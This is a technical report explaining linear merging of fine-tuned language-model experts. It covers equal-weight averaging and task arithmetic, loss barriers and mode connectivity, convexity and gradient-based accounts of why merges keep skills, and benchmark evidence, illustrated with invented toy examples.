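# Linear merging of fine-tuned expert language models: why equal-weight averaging works and where it fails

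## What linear merging is

Linear merging combines several neural networks into one by multiplying each network's parameters by a fixed number and adding the results. The operation involves no training. Developers of large language models use it mostly to combine skills. They fine-tune separate copies of one model, perhaps one on mathematics and another on computer code, then merge the copies into a single model that they hope will be good at both. The simplest version gives every copy equal weight. The average often keeps much of each skill, even though nothing during training coordinates the changes made to different copies.

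A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are the numbers it uses in this computation. According to *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a University of New Mexico teaching resource, about half of the parameters are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and about 38% are in attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which makes the desired output slightly more probable. Pre-training does this on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues training the model on a narrower set of examples, or with rewards for correct answers.

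A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment. Developers fine-tune copies of one starting checkpoint, each on a single domain or skill, and merge the resulting models, which are called experts. The starting checkpoint may be a raw pre-trained model or one that already follows instructions, as in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a commercial model it built partly by merging. The shared start matters because merging adds numbers position by position. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that two networks that begin from different random numbers can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. Averaging them then mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning from one checkpoint largely keeps corresponding units in the same positions.

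An expert in a linear merge is a complete model with a known speciality. The word has a different meaning in mixture-of-experts models, where an expert is one of many sub-networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Jacob Morrison and a co-author point out in the newsletter *Interconnects* that the sub-networks in Mixtral, a well-known model of this type, do not specialise by subject.

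### The two formulas

Let θᵢ stand for the full list of parameters of expert number i, and let cᵢ be its coefficient, the number that multiplies it. The weighted average of N experts is

θ_merged = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c_N θ_N, where the coefficients sum to 1.

If every coefficient is 1/N, the result is the equal-weight average, which many papers call a uniform soup.

The other way to write a merge begins from the starting checkpoint, θ₀. Subtracting it from an expert leaves the expert's task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which records how far fine-tuning moved each parameter and in which direction. The merge adds scaled task vectors back to the start:

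θ_merged = θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + … + c_N τ_N.

Here the coefficients may sum to anything. Their sum is the total scale of the merge, and the method that leaves it free is task arithmetic. Writing S for the total scale and multiplying out the task vectors gives

θ_merged = (1 − S)θ₀ + c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c_N θ_N.

When S is 1, the starting checkpoint drops out and the formula reduces to the weighted average. When S is below 1, some of the starting checkpoint stays in the mixture. When S is above 1, the starting checkpoint has a negative weight, and the merge is further from the start than the average is.

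Suppose a parameter is 1.00 in the starting checkpoint and 1.06, 0.97 and 1.03 in three experts. Its entries in the task vectors are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.03, which sum to 0.06. Equal-weight averaging adds a third of that sum to the starting value, giving 1.02. Using a coefficient of 0.7 for each expert adds 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, giving 1.042. Both merges weight the experts equally, but the coefficients sum to 1 in the first and 2.1 in the second, so the second moves the parameter 2.1 times as far in the same direction.

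Every merge with equal coefficients lies on one straight line in parameter space, which runs from the starting checkpoint through the equal-weight average. The total scale sets how far along the line the merge sits. When task arithmetic uses one coefficient for all experts, it differs from averaging only in the length of the update, though papers often list the two as competing methods. In *FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of combining models, averaging gives each of five experts a coefficient of 1/5 and task arithmetic gives each 0.3, so the total scales are 1 and 1.5. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used 1/N by default but found that some merges did best with a total scale above 1.

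The ratio can also change while the total scale stays at 1. This can happen in a sequential merge, which adds experts one at a time. One of the procedures in *FusionEval* averages the current model half-and-half with each new expert. After five experts, the coefficients are 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, in the order the experts were added, which is far from an equal-weight average.

In the one-parameter example, the second expert's fine-tuning lowered the parameter by 0.03 and the third expert's raised it by 0.03, so the two changes cancel. The merged value ends up above the starting value, while the second expert's value was below it. If the second expert's skill depends on that decrease, the merge damages the skill. This loss of one expert's ability when another's update is added is called interference. More elaborate merging formulas try to reduce it by dropping or reweighting individual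 entries of the task vectors before adding them.

### Four uses of the same arithmetic

Averaging parameters is older than language models. Cohere's report distinguishes four practices that use the same formula for different purposes.

One form of linear merging averages checkpoints from different moments of a single training run. Training on random batches makes the parameters jitter around a good value, and averaging smooths out the jitter. Morrison and a co-author trace this idea to a 1988 paper. It entered modern deep learning in 2018, when Izmailov and colleagues showed that averaging such checkpoints improves generalisation to new data.

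Another practice is to average the final weights of several training runs on the same task. The runs may differ only in their random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and other random choices, or they may also use different training settings. Wortsman and colleagues called such averages "model soups" in 2022, so "soup" can mean either an average of runs on one task or an average of experts in different tasks.

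Developers also average an expert with its own starting checkpoint to recover skills that fine-tuning tends to weaken. Cohere's experts, for instance, started from a model that could handle long documents, but lost part of that ability when trained on short ones. Blending the starting checkpoint back in restored much of it and kept the new skill. In the task-vector formula, this is a merge with one expert and a coefficient below 1.

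The fourth practice, and the subject of this report, is merging experts in different skills. This is more demanding than averaging checkpoints of one run or runs with different seeds, where every model can already do the same task. The experts are trained on different data, and none of them can do everything the merged model should. Jang and colleagues, for example, merged an expert in summarising with an expert in translating and tested the result on instructions that required both together. The merged model beat a model trained jointly on many tasks by an average of 2.71 points over five such tests, on a measure of overlap with reference answers.

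Equal-weight averaging also scales down each expert's update. With five experts, the merged model gets only a fifth of the update that taught one of them mathematics. If the other four updates had no effect on mathematics, the merged model would do as well at it as a model whose weights were one-fifth mathematics expert and four-fifths starting checkpoint. Explaining why averaging works therefore requires explaining why such a small fraction of an update is often enough, or why the other updates help.

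### Alternatives and what they cost

Ensembling keeps all the experts and, for each new token, takes a weighted sum of their predicted probabilities. This may give good answers, but N experts need N forward passes per token, and all N must stay in memory. A merged model needs one pass per token and the memory of one model.

Routing lets the coefficients depend on the input, so a question about code can draw mainly on the code expert. It needs more memory than a merge because the experts have to remain available, and the component that sets the coefficients usually needs some training. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, compared the three methods on 256 language tasks with ten experts from one small model. Ensembling gave a lower average loss than merging, and routing gave the lowest among methods that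 did not know in advance which task a question came from. Their experts were adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the model's own, and their merge averaged the two matrices of each pair separately. This is close to a linear merge of the updates but not identical, so applying the ranking to fully fine-tuned experts calls for some caution.

Joint training trains one model on all the data together instead of training separate experts, so there is only one model to run and no merging step. But changing the recipe for one domain can force developers to retune the whole run, as Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. With separate experts, a team can retrain its own expert and merge again.

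The main alternative to merging is multi-teacher distillation, which trains a student model to imitate several experts. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with five experts. The student responds to a prompt from one domain, such as terminal use. At each token of the response, the expert for that domain computes the probabilities it would have assigned, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to them. This is called "on-policy" distillation because the student learns from its own responses. According to the report, it is preferable to parameter averaging because averaging improves some domains while making others worse. A simpler version trains the student on responses that the experts generated beforehand. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that used the on-policy version, and MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash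 among those that used recorded responses.

A distilled student takes as much compute to run as a merged model, but far more to build. For five experts with 4 billion parameters each, Cai and colleagues measured 0.62 minutes for task arithmetic and about 10 hours of training on 16 GPUs for on-policy distillation. Distillation from recorded responses took about 16 hours, or 24 for experts with 8 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues found that on-policy distillation took longer than training on recorded responses. In one of their settings, with an 8-billion-parameter model, it used 383 GPU-hours rather than 26, with nearly the same accuracy. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Cai and colleagues count the time the experts need to generate the responses, while Xie and colleagues leave it out. Merging itself takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing good coefficients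 requires testing each candidate on GPUs.

### Measuring what a merge keeps

Researchers judge a merge by benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, and compare the merged model with the expert in each skill. There are two common ways to turn the comparison into a number. The normalised score is the merged model's score divided by the matching expert's score, so that 1 means parity. Recovery also takes account of where the starting checkpoint stood:

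recovery = (merged − start) / (expert − start).

A recovery of 0% means the merged model is no better than the starting checkpoint, and 100% means it keeps the expert's whole gain. To calculate recovery across several benchmarks, Xie and colleagues divide the sum of the merged model's gains by the sum of the experts' gains.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of one model. The scores below are invented.

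| Skill | Start | Expert | Merged | Normalised score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 70 | 68 | 0.97 | 93% |
| Code | 30 | 50 | 51 | 1.02 | 105% |
| Science | 40 | 50 | 49 | 0.98 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 60 | 80 | 76 | 0.95 | 80% |
| Tool use | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0% |
| All five | | | | 0.88 (mean) | 67% (pooled) |

The merge keeps four skills nearly intact and loses the fifth, tool use, but its mean normalised score of 0.88 could be mistaken for small losses on every skill. Even the normalised score for tool use understates the loss, because the starting checkpoint already had half of the expert's score before fine-tuning. The unmerged starting checkpoint would have a mean normalised score of 0.64. Recovery is correctly zero at the starting checkpoint's score, but pooling it across skills still hides the lost one. Recovery is also unsteady where the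 expert gained little. In the science row, one point on the benchmark changes recovery by ten percentage points.

A real merge can have a high mean score and still do badly on one task. With task arithmetic on the five 4-billion-parameter experts, Cai and colleagues obtained a mean normalised score of 0.91. On tool use, the merged model scored 31.1 against the expert's 66.0, a normalised score of 0.47. The four experts with no training in tool use scored between 29.7 and 29.8 there. If the starting checkpoint was at about that level, the merge recovered about 4% of what the tool-use expert had learned. Cai and colleagues therefore report the lowest normalised score alongside the mean, and Xie and colleagues choose the candidate merge that does best on its worst task.

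## Theory from the shape of the loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss forms a landscape with one point for every setting of the parameters, and fine-tuning moves an expert to a low point for its own task. Averaging two experts gives a model halfway between them, at a point that neither training run visited, and there is no obvious reason for the loss to be low there.

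The loss of a neural network is not convex, so averaging two good models can produce a bad one. If the loss were convex, the loss at any point between two models would be at most the matching weighted average of their losses, and an equal-weight average could be no worse than the mean of the two. A one-parameter example shows how this can fail without convexity. With L = (x² − 1)², models at x = 1 and x = −1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, at x = 0, has a loss of 1. A theory of merging has to explain why experts fine-tuned from the same starting checkpoint usually avoid such an increase in loss.

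### Loss barriers

The loss barrier between two models is the height of the hump on the straight line between them. *BUMP* (2026), a paper about peaks on such lines, gives the definition that Frankle and colleagues introduced in 2020. For models A and B with about the same loss,

barrier = (highest loss on the line from θ_A to θ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. To measure the barrier, researchers mix the models in steps, such as 10% of one and 90% of the other, then 20% and 80%, and compute the loss of each mixture on the same data. In the example above, the barrier is 1.

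The condition that A and B have similar losses rarely holds for experts in different skills. On a mathematics test, a mathematics expert has a much lower loss than a code expert. Suppose L = (x − 1)² and the models are again at 1 and −1, with losses of 0 and 4. The loss falls steadily from the model at −1 to the model at 1, yet the formula gives a barrier of 4 − 2 = 2. Two other definitions give a barrier of zero here. Song and Zheng subtract the loss of the worse model, and Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, compare each point on the line with the matching mixture of the two endpoint losses. But a zero barrier in Song and Zheng's sense means only that the merged model is no worse than the worse of the two. A merge could meet that standard while being as bad at mathematics as the code expert and as bad at code as the mathematics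 expert.

In 2018 two groups, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues, found that low-loss curves can join independently trained networks even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. The average of two networks lies on that straight line, so a low-loss curve between them does not ensure that their average has low loss. Frankle and colleagues then studied when networks trained with different random seeds stay connected by a low-loss straight line. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), later researchers commonly observe such lines when the networks branched from a common early checkpoint or when the units of one network have been rearranged to match the other's.

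Developers of language models now rely on the first setting. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), for instance, appeals to linear mode connectivity to justify mixing an "Instruct" model with a "Thinking" model. Benchmark scores test the same idea less directly, because they measure whether one mixture works rather than how the loss changes along the path to it.

### Random starts and shared starts

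Averaging networks trained from different random starts usually fails because their units are in different orders. This can happen even with two hidden units. Suppose each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two units. In network A the weights are 1 and −1, so the first unit responds to positive inputs, the second responds to negative ones, and the output is the absolute value of the input. Network B has the same weights in the opposite order and computes the same function. Averaging A and B makes both weights 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

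A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units. Song and Zheng point out that a network with L such layers therefore has (n!)^L parameter settings that compute the same function. Ainsworth and colleagues searched for the order that best aligned one network with another, and *BUMP* reports that they reached a barrier of zero after reordering.

Reordering is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their weights can also change in other ways without changing the function they compute. For example, an attention layer compares queries with keys, and multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every comparison unchanged. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured barriers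 between independently trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on text from Wikipedia. They first tried a method that makes the two sets of weights as similar as possible. They then tried their own method, which uses gradient descent to learn function-preserving changes to both models that lower the loss on the line between them.

| Size of each Pythia model | Barrier, no alignment | Barrier, weights matched | Barrier, alignment learned |
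|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

In the usual units, a rise of 4.60 in the loss means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 100, so averaging the unaligned models produces an unusable model. The learned changes do not alter what each model computes, so most of the original barrier must come from how the two models store their functions. This may not explain the whole barrier. For a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, the barrier stayed significantly higher than for Pythia models of similar size, which Li and Shen suggest could reflect training data, initialisation or the course of training.

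Experts from one starting checkpoint avoid most of this trouble, because their units stay in matching positions. They are also close together, which limits how high a barrier can be. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for two models:

L(average) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)) ≤ (K/8) × (distance between A and B)²,

where K is the greatest curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it can bend. Halving the distance cuts the permitted barrier to a quarter. The bound is only a ceiling, and without a value of K for a large language model it yields no number. It does suggest why experts might become harder to merge as longer training carries them apart.

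### What convexity guarantees

Near a minimum, a smooth loss looks roughly like a bowl. If all the experts lie inside one bowl, a short calculation shows how good their average is. Let θ̄ be the equal-weight average of N experts and dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ the displacement of expert i from it. Let g be the slope of the loss at θ̄ and H the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. For a quadratic loss, the following is exact:

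L(θᵢ) = L(θ̄) + g·dᵢ + ½ dᵢᵀH dᵢ.

Now take the mean over all the experts. Displacements from an average sum to zero, so the slope term vanishes, leaving

mean of L(θᵢ) = L(θ̄) + ½ × mean of dᵢᵀH dᵢ.

The mean loss of the experts equals the loss of their average plus half their mean squared distance from that average, weighted by curvature. In a bowl-shaped loss the curvature is never negative, so the loss of the average is no higher than the experts' mean loss. The gap grows as the experts spread out, particularly in directions where the loss curves sharply. The bound in the previous subsection covers the opposite case, in which the loss curves downwards as sharply as K allows.

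In the example with L = (x − 1)² and models at 1 and −1, the two models have losses of 0 and 4, so their mean loss is 2. The averaged model is at 0 and has a loss of 1. The curvature is 2 and the mean squared distance from the averaged model is 1, so the last term is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which equals the difference between the mean loss and the averaged model's loss. The averaged model's loss is below the mean loss, as the formula implies, but above the better model's loss of 0.

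The guarantee is more useful when the models were trained on the same task. Models trained on one task with different seeds all have about the same loss, so a merged model that only matches their mean loss is as good as a typical one. It may even beat all of them. With L = x², the models at 1 and −1 both have a loss of 1, and their average has a loss of 0. When the models are experts in different skills, most of them do poorly on any one task, so their mean loss on that task is high and the guarantee is weak. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), accordingly treats merging on one task and merging across tasks as separate problems.

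A merge can satisfy the guarantee and still lose everything the experts learned. Suppose the starting checkpoint is at 0, one expert moves to 1 to minimise (x − 1)², and the other moves to −1 to minimise (x + 1)². Their task vectors cancel, so the average is the starting checkpoint. Its loss on each task is 1, which is lower than the experts' mean loss of 2, but recovery is zero on both tasks.

The guarantee weakens as more experts are merged. Suppose a mathematics expert has a loss of 0.5 on a mathematics test, while the starting checkpoint and four other experts each have a loss of 1.5. The five experts' mean loss is 1.3, so convexity alone guarantees only a fifth of the improvement from fine-tuning. Assuming a quadratic loss allows a sharper estimate. If the mathematics expert is at the minimum and the other updates have no effect on mathematics, the equal-weight average is a fifth of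 the way from the starting checkpoint to the minimum. The remaining excess loss is (4/5)² = 0.64 of the original, so the merge keeps 36% of the improvement. Raising every coefficient to 0.3, as Cai and colleagues did, increases this to 51%.

These percentages describe loss, which benchmark scores may not follow closely. But if a five-expert average keeps nearly all of a skill, a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at the expert is not enough to explain it. Fine-tuning may have moved the expert's weights further than its task required.

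### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Another explanation compares a merged model with an ensemble of the same experts. The ensemble in question averages their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If a small change τ in the parameters changes the logits in proportion, then

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jτ,

where f stands for the logits on some input and J for their rates of change with respect to the parameters. Under this approximation, averaging the experts' parameters gives the same logits as averaging the experts' logits. The merged model would behave like the ensemble.

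Wortsman and colleagues worked out how far the two can differ in their 2022 paper on model soups. For an equal mixture of two models,

L(averaged weights) − L(averaged logits) ≈ ⅛(V − C).

C is the curvature of the loss at the midpoint, taking the distance between the two models as one unit. V is the variance of the difference between the two models' logits over the possible answers, weighted by the merged model's probabilities and averaged over inputs. If the logits change linearly between the models, C equals V and the gap disappears. The gap is also small when C and V are both small. C is small when the loss is flat, and V is small when the predictions are confident, because nearly all the probability is on one answer.

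Comparing the merged model with the ensemble gives a second way to derive the guarantee about the mean. The usual loss is convex in the logits, though not in the parameters, so an ensemble that averages logits never has a higher loss than the mean of its members' losses. If the merged model closely matches the ensemble, its loss is at most slightly above that mean, without assuming that all the experts share a bowl. But the guarantee is still relative to the mean over all the experts, so it has the same weakness when they have different skills.

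In *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare averaging models' weights with averaging their outputs. For a single layer without a non-linear step, the two are identical. They can differ if the layer then replaces negative values with zero. For example, if two models have values of 3 and −3 before this step, their outputs are 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. Averaging the weights first gives a value of 0 and an output of 0. In their experiments on image classifiers, averaging outputs generally preserved more of what the models could express, while averaging weights was competitive in accuracy. They also argue that averaging makes a model more stable because it halves the variance of independent weights. This can explain little about experts fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because their weights are nearly the same before averaging.

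Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested the linear approximation on the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They added random noise to its parameters, noted where its preferred next token changed, and checked how many of those changes the linear formula reproduced. It reproduced 97.5% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00025, 89.7% at 0.001, and 25.3% at 0.006. The approximation is therefore good for small changes but loses accuracy within a fairly narrow range. Fine-tuning does not move parameters at random, so the same thresholds may not apply to experts.

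### Experts close to the pretrained weights

The arguments so far work best when experts are close to their starting checkpoint. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) asked how many useful models lie near a checkpoint. They took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and, without any training, made 500 copies of each by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every parameter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number using arithmetic, it rose from 8% to 60%.

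The improved copies were specialists, and one that did well on one task often did worse than the original on another. Gan and Isola ranked the copies on seven tasks, and the rankings agreed less as the models grew. In a small experiment with curves instead of text, such specialists appeared only after pre-training on several kinds of curve. Without pre-training there were no good models nearby, and pre-training on the kind of curve used in the test left nothing to improve.

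Gan and Isola exploited the specialists by sampling 5,000 noisy copies, keeping the 50 that scored best on 200 examples, and choosing each answer by a vote among them. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on Countdown from 64.8% to 85.0%. Part of the gain on such tests is superficial. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had answered incorrectly.

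Other researchers dispute how much these results reveal about the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 noisy copies each, and found GSM8K experts for 12 of the models. On average, only 20% of the selected copies still beat the original on new questions, so luck on the selection set probably accounts for many apparent experts. In Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, restricting the search to a few fixed directions beat the ordinary search in two of four trials and lost in the other two. Lžičař warns that experts may be common but hard to identify. Dufour and colleagues reproduced the large gains from voting, then obtained similar gains without changing the parameters, by adding a fixed random bias to each copy's logits. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems,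 this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the parameters reached 74.7% with the same search budget. They conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to produce the gains, though they do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

*Neural Thickets* makes it more plausible that fine-tuning can find an expert without moving far from the starting weights, and that large models tolerate small parameter changes in many directions. Gan and Isola combined their experts by voting, or by training one model on the answers of the selected copies. They never averaged the experts' parameters, so the paper does not show that a model whose parameters lie between those of two experts is good at both tasks.

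In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) searched 5,000 noisy copies of a model for the best expert on each of two tasks, then merged the two experts with equal weight. Across five models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, the merged model beat the original on both tasks in 26.9% of 525 trials and was worse on at least one task in 57.9%. The mean change across the two tasks was a gain of 0.36 percentage points, but the worse of the two changes averaged a loss of 0.33 points. Choosing pairs carefully and testing up to 50 merges for each pair of tasks raised the success rate to 53.1%. Searching for one noisy copy that was good at both tasks, without merging, had a success rate of 49.7%.

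Ji and colleagues also give an example in which closeness does not help at all. Let x and y be two parameters, both 0 in the starting checkpoint. The score on task A is x − 2y and the score on task B is y − 2x. One expert raises x by a small amount ε, which gains ε on task A and loses 2ε on task B. The other raises y by ε, which gains ε on task B and loses 2ε on task A. Averaging the two experts gives a model that scores −ε/2 on both tasks, which is below the starting checkpoint however small ε is. Both scores are linear in x and y, so there is no barrier, and the merged model gets exactly the mean of the two experts' scores. That mean is negative because each expert harms the other's task by twice as much as it helps its own.

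Averaging many random experts for the same task also disappoints, but for a different reason. Dufour and colleagues compared a soup of noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, selected from 1,000, with a vote among 50 copies selected from 5,000.

| Task | Original model (%) | Soup (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 68.4 | 91.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 80.7 |
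| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0 | 36.5 | 48.3 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 64.3 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.6 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 31.9 | 42.6 |

The soup gained 0.6 points on average, and the vote gained 11.6. The larger search cannot explain most of the difference, because a vote based on 1,000 copies still reached 74.7% on MATH-500. One simple explanation is that random changes to billions of parameters are almost at right angles to one another, so they mostly cancel in an average. An equal-weight average of 50 such changes is only 1/√50, or about a seventh, as far from the original as each copy is. The soup is therefore nearly the original model, whereas the vote keeps all 50 copies and their different answers. Fine-tuned experts may fare better, because training moves each one in a direction suited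 to the task, and experts trained on the same task can share much of that direction.

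## Theory from adding separate updates

Other theories of merging start from the updates rather than from the loss between finished experts. Joint training adds up the gradients of all the tasks at every step, while merging adds up the experts' updates once, after they have all finished training. If the two sums are nearly equal, a merged model should resemble a jointly trained one.

### Task vectors as gradients

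The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly subtracting η∇L from the parameters, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose each expert takes one step from the starting checkpoint θ₀ and computes its gradient over its whole training set, which makes this a full-batch step. The task vector of expert t is then

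τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ₀).

Adding N of these task vectors to the start with the same coefficient c gives

θ_merged = θ₀ − cη(∇L₁(θ₀) + … + ∇L_N(θ₀)).

This is exactly one step of joint training on the sum of the losses, with learning rate cη. For an equal-weight average, c is 1/N, so the merge equals one step on the mean loss at the experts' own learning rate. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity and concludes that task arithmetic approximates joint training.

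From the second step on the identity is only approximate. Each expert now computes its gradient at its own position, whereas joint training computes every gradient at one shared position. Let g_t be task t's gradient at the starting checkpoint and H_t its curvature there. After one step the expert is at θ₀ − ηg_t, where its gradient is about g_t − ηH_t g_t. After two steps its task vector is therefore

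τ_t ≈ −2ηg_t + η²H_t g_t.

Let ḡ and H̄ be the mean gradient and the mean curvature over the tasks. Averaging the experts changes the parameters by −2ηḡ + η² × (mean of H_t g_t). Two steps of joint training on the mean loss change them by −2ηḡ + η²H̄ḡ. The terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

average − joint ≈ η² × mean of (H_t − H̄)(g_t − ḡ).

The error vanishes if all the tasks have the same curvature or the same gradient. It is large when the tasks with unusual gradients also have unusual curvature. For a general coefficient c, the same calculation gives an error of cη² Σ_t H_t(g_t − cG), where G is the sum of the gradients. The theorem in Zhou and colleagues' paper gives an error term of the same order in η, but its printed formula has the opposite sign and lacks the factor c.

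After k steps this error is k(k − 1)/2 times as large, so it grows roughly as η²k². A small learning rate does not by itself make the error small, because an expert with half the learning rate needs about twice as many steps to learn as much, which leaves η²k² unchanged. The approximation is good only if the total amount of training, ηk, is small compared with the inverse of the curvature. Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error for simple feed-forward networks. It contains the same factor k(k − 1)/2 and the cube of the product of all the layers' norms, which measure how much each layer can amplify its input. Twenty layers with a norm of 2 would contribute a factor of 2⁶⁰, so the bound is too large to be useful for a deep network.

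### Evidence for the gradient account

Zhou and colleagues tested the account on seven image-classification datasets. Merging experts after one epoch (a single pass through the training data) gave about the same accuracy as merging experts trained to convergence. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, though less clearly on a satellite-image dataset and a texture dataset. The gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Zhou and colleagues also cite their earlier study, in which merging more often within a fixed training budget gave better results. This fits the theory, because merging after every full-batch step and restarting from the result would be joint training.

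The experiments show that the early direction of training persists, which is a weaker result than the identity. In the theorem, an epoch is one full-batch step, but an epoch of ordinary training has one step per small batch, often thousands in all. The results are also consistent with short training helping only because it keeps the experts close together.

*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) compares a merge with joint training more directly, though on a classifier with only 15 parameters. The starting model had a loss of 1.234 on two tasks together, and joint training reduced this to 0.911. Averaging two experts reduced it to 0.928, about 95% of the improvement from joint training, even though each expert had been trained to convergence by gradient descent.

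Fine-tuning of language models breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. It takes many steps on small batches, which make each gradient noisy, and it usually uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. At the first step, this division leaves little more than the gradient's sign, so each parameter moves up or down by about η. Suppose three tasks have gradients of 10, −1 and −1 for one parameter. The gradients sum to 8, so joint training lowers the parameter. With Adam, one expert lowers it by about η and the other two each raise it by about η, so adding the task vectors raises it. The identity can therefore fail at the first step, even with full batches. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover Adam, but argue that the intuition still holds if Adam behaves roughly like gradient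 descent.

In each layer, a few directions make up most of the gradient. Crisostomi also infers from the gradient account that task vectors inherit this structure, and uses it to compress them and reduce interference between them.

### A toy case for the total scale

The gradient account does not determine how large the coefficients should be. The examples in this subsection use invented losses. Two tasks have losses (x − 1)² and (y − 1)², and the starting checkpoint is at (0, 0), where both losses are 1. Each expert solves its own task, so the experts are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the two task vectors gives (1, 1), which solves both tasks. Averaging the experts gives (0.5, 0.5), where each loss is 0.25.

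This case also shows how the average falls behind joint training. With a learning rate of 0.1, x and y both change as follows.

| Steps | Joint training on the mean loss | Average of the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Many | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The gap after two steps is η² = 0.01, as the formula predicts. With long training, the gap becomes as large as the average's whole update. Adding the task vectors with coefficients of 1 instead matches joint training on the summed loss at every step, because neither task's loss depends on the parameter that the other expert changes.

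With N such tasks, each with its own parameter, the average moves each parameter 1/N of the way. This removes 2/N − 1/N² of the loss, which is 75% for two tasks, 56% for three and 36% for five. The five-task figure matches the earlier estimate for a mathematics expert whose four partners have no effect on mathematics.

If both tasks instead have the loss (x − 1)², both experts move x to 1. Averaging their updates also gives 1, which solves both tasks, but adding them gives 2, where the loss is as high as at the start. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose five tasks share one parameter, s, and each also has its own parameter, p. Every task has the loss w(s − 1)² + (1 − w)(p − 1)², so w is the share of the loss that depends on s.

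| Shared part of the loss (w) | Best total scale | Loss removed at the best scale | Loss removed by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 100% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 69% | 68% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Even a small overlap sharply lowers the best total scale, because the merge adds the shared change five times. When half the loss depends on the shared parameter, the average is almost as good as the best linear merge with equal coefficients. A moderate overlap could therefore explain Jang and colleagues' finding that total scales only slightly above 1 sometimes work best.

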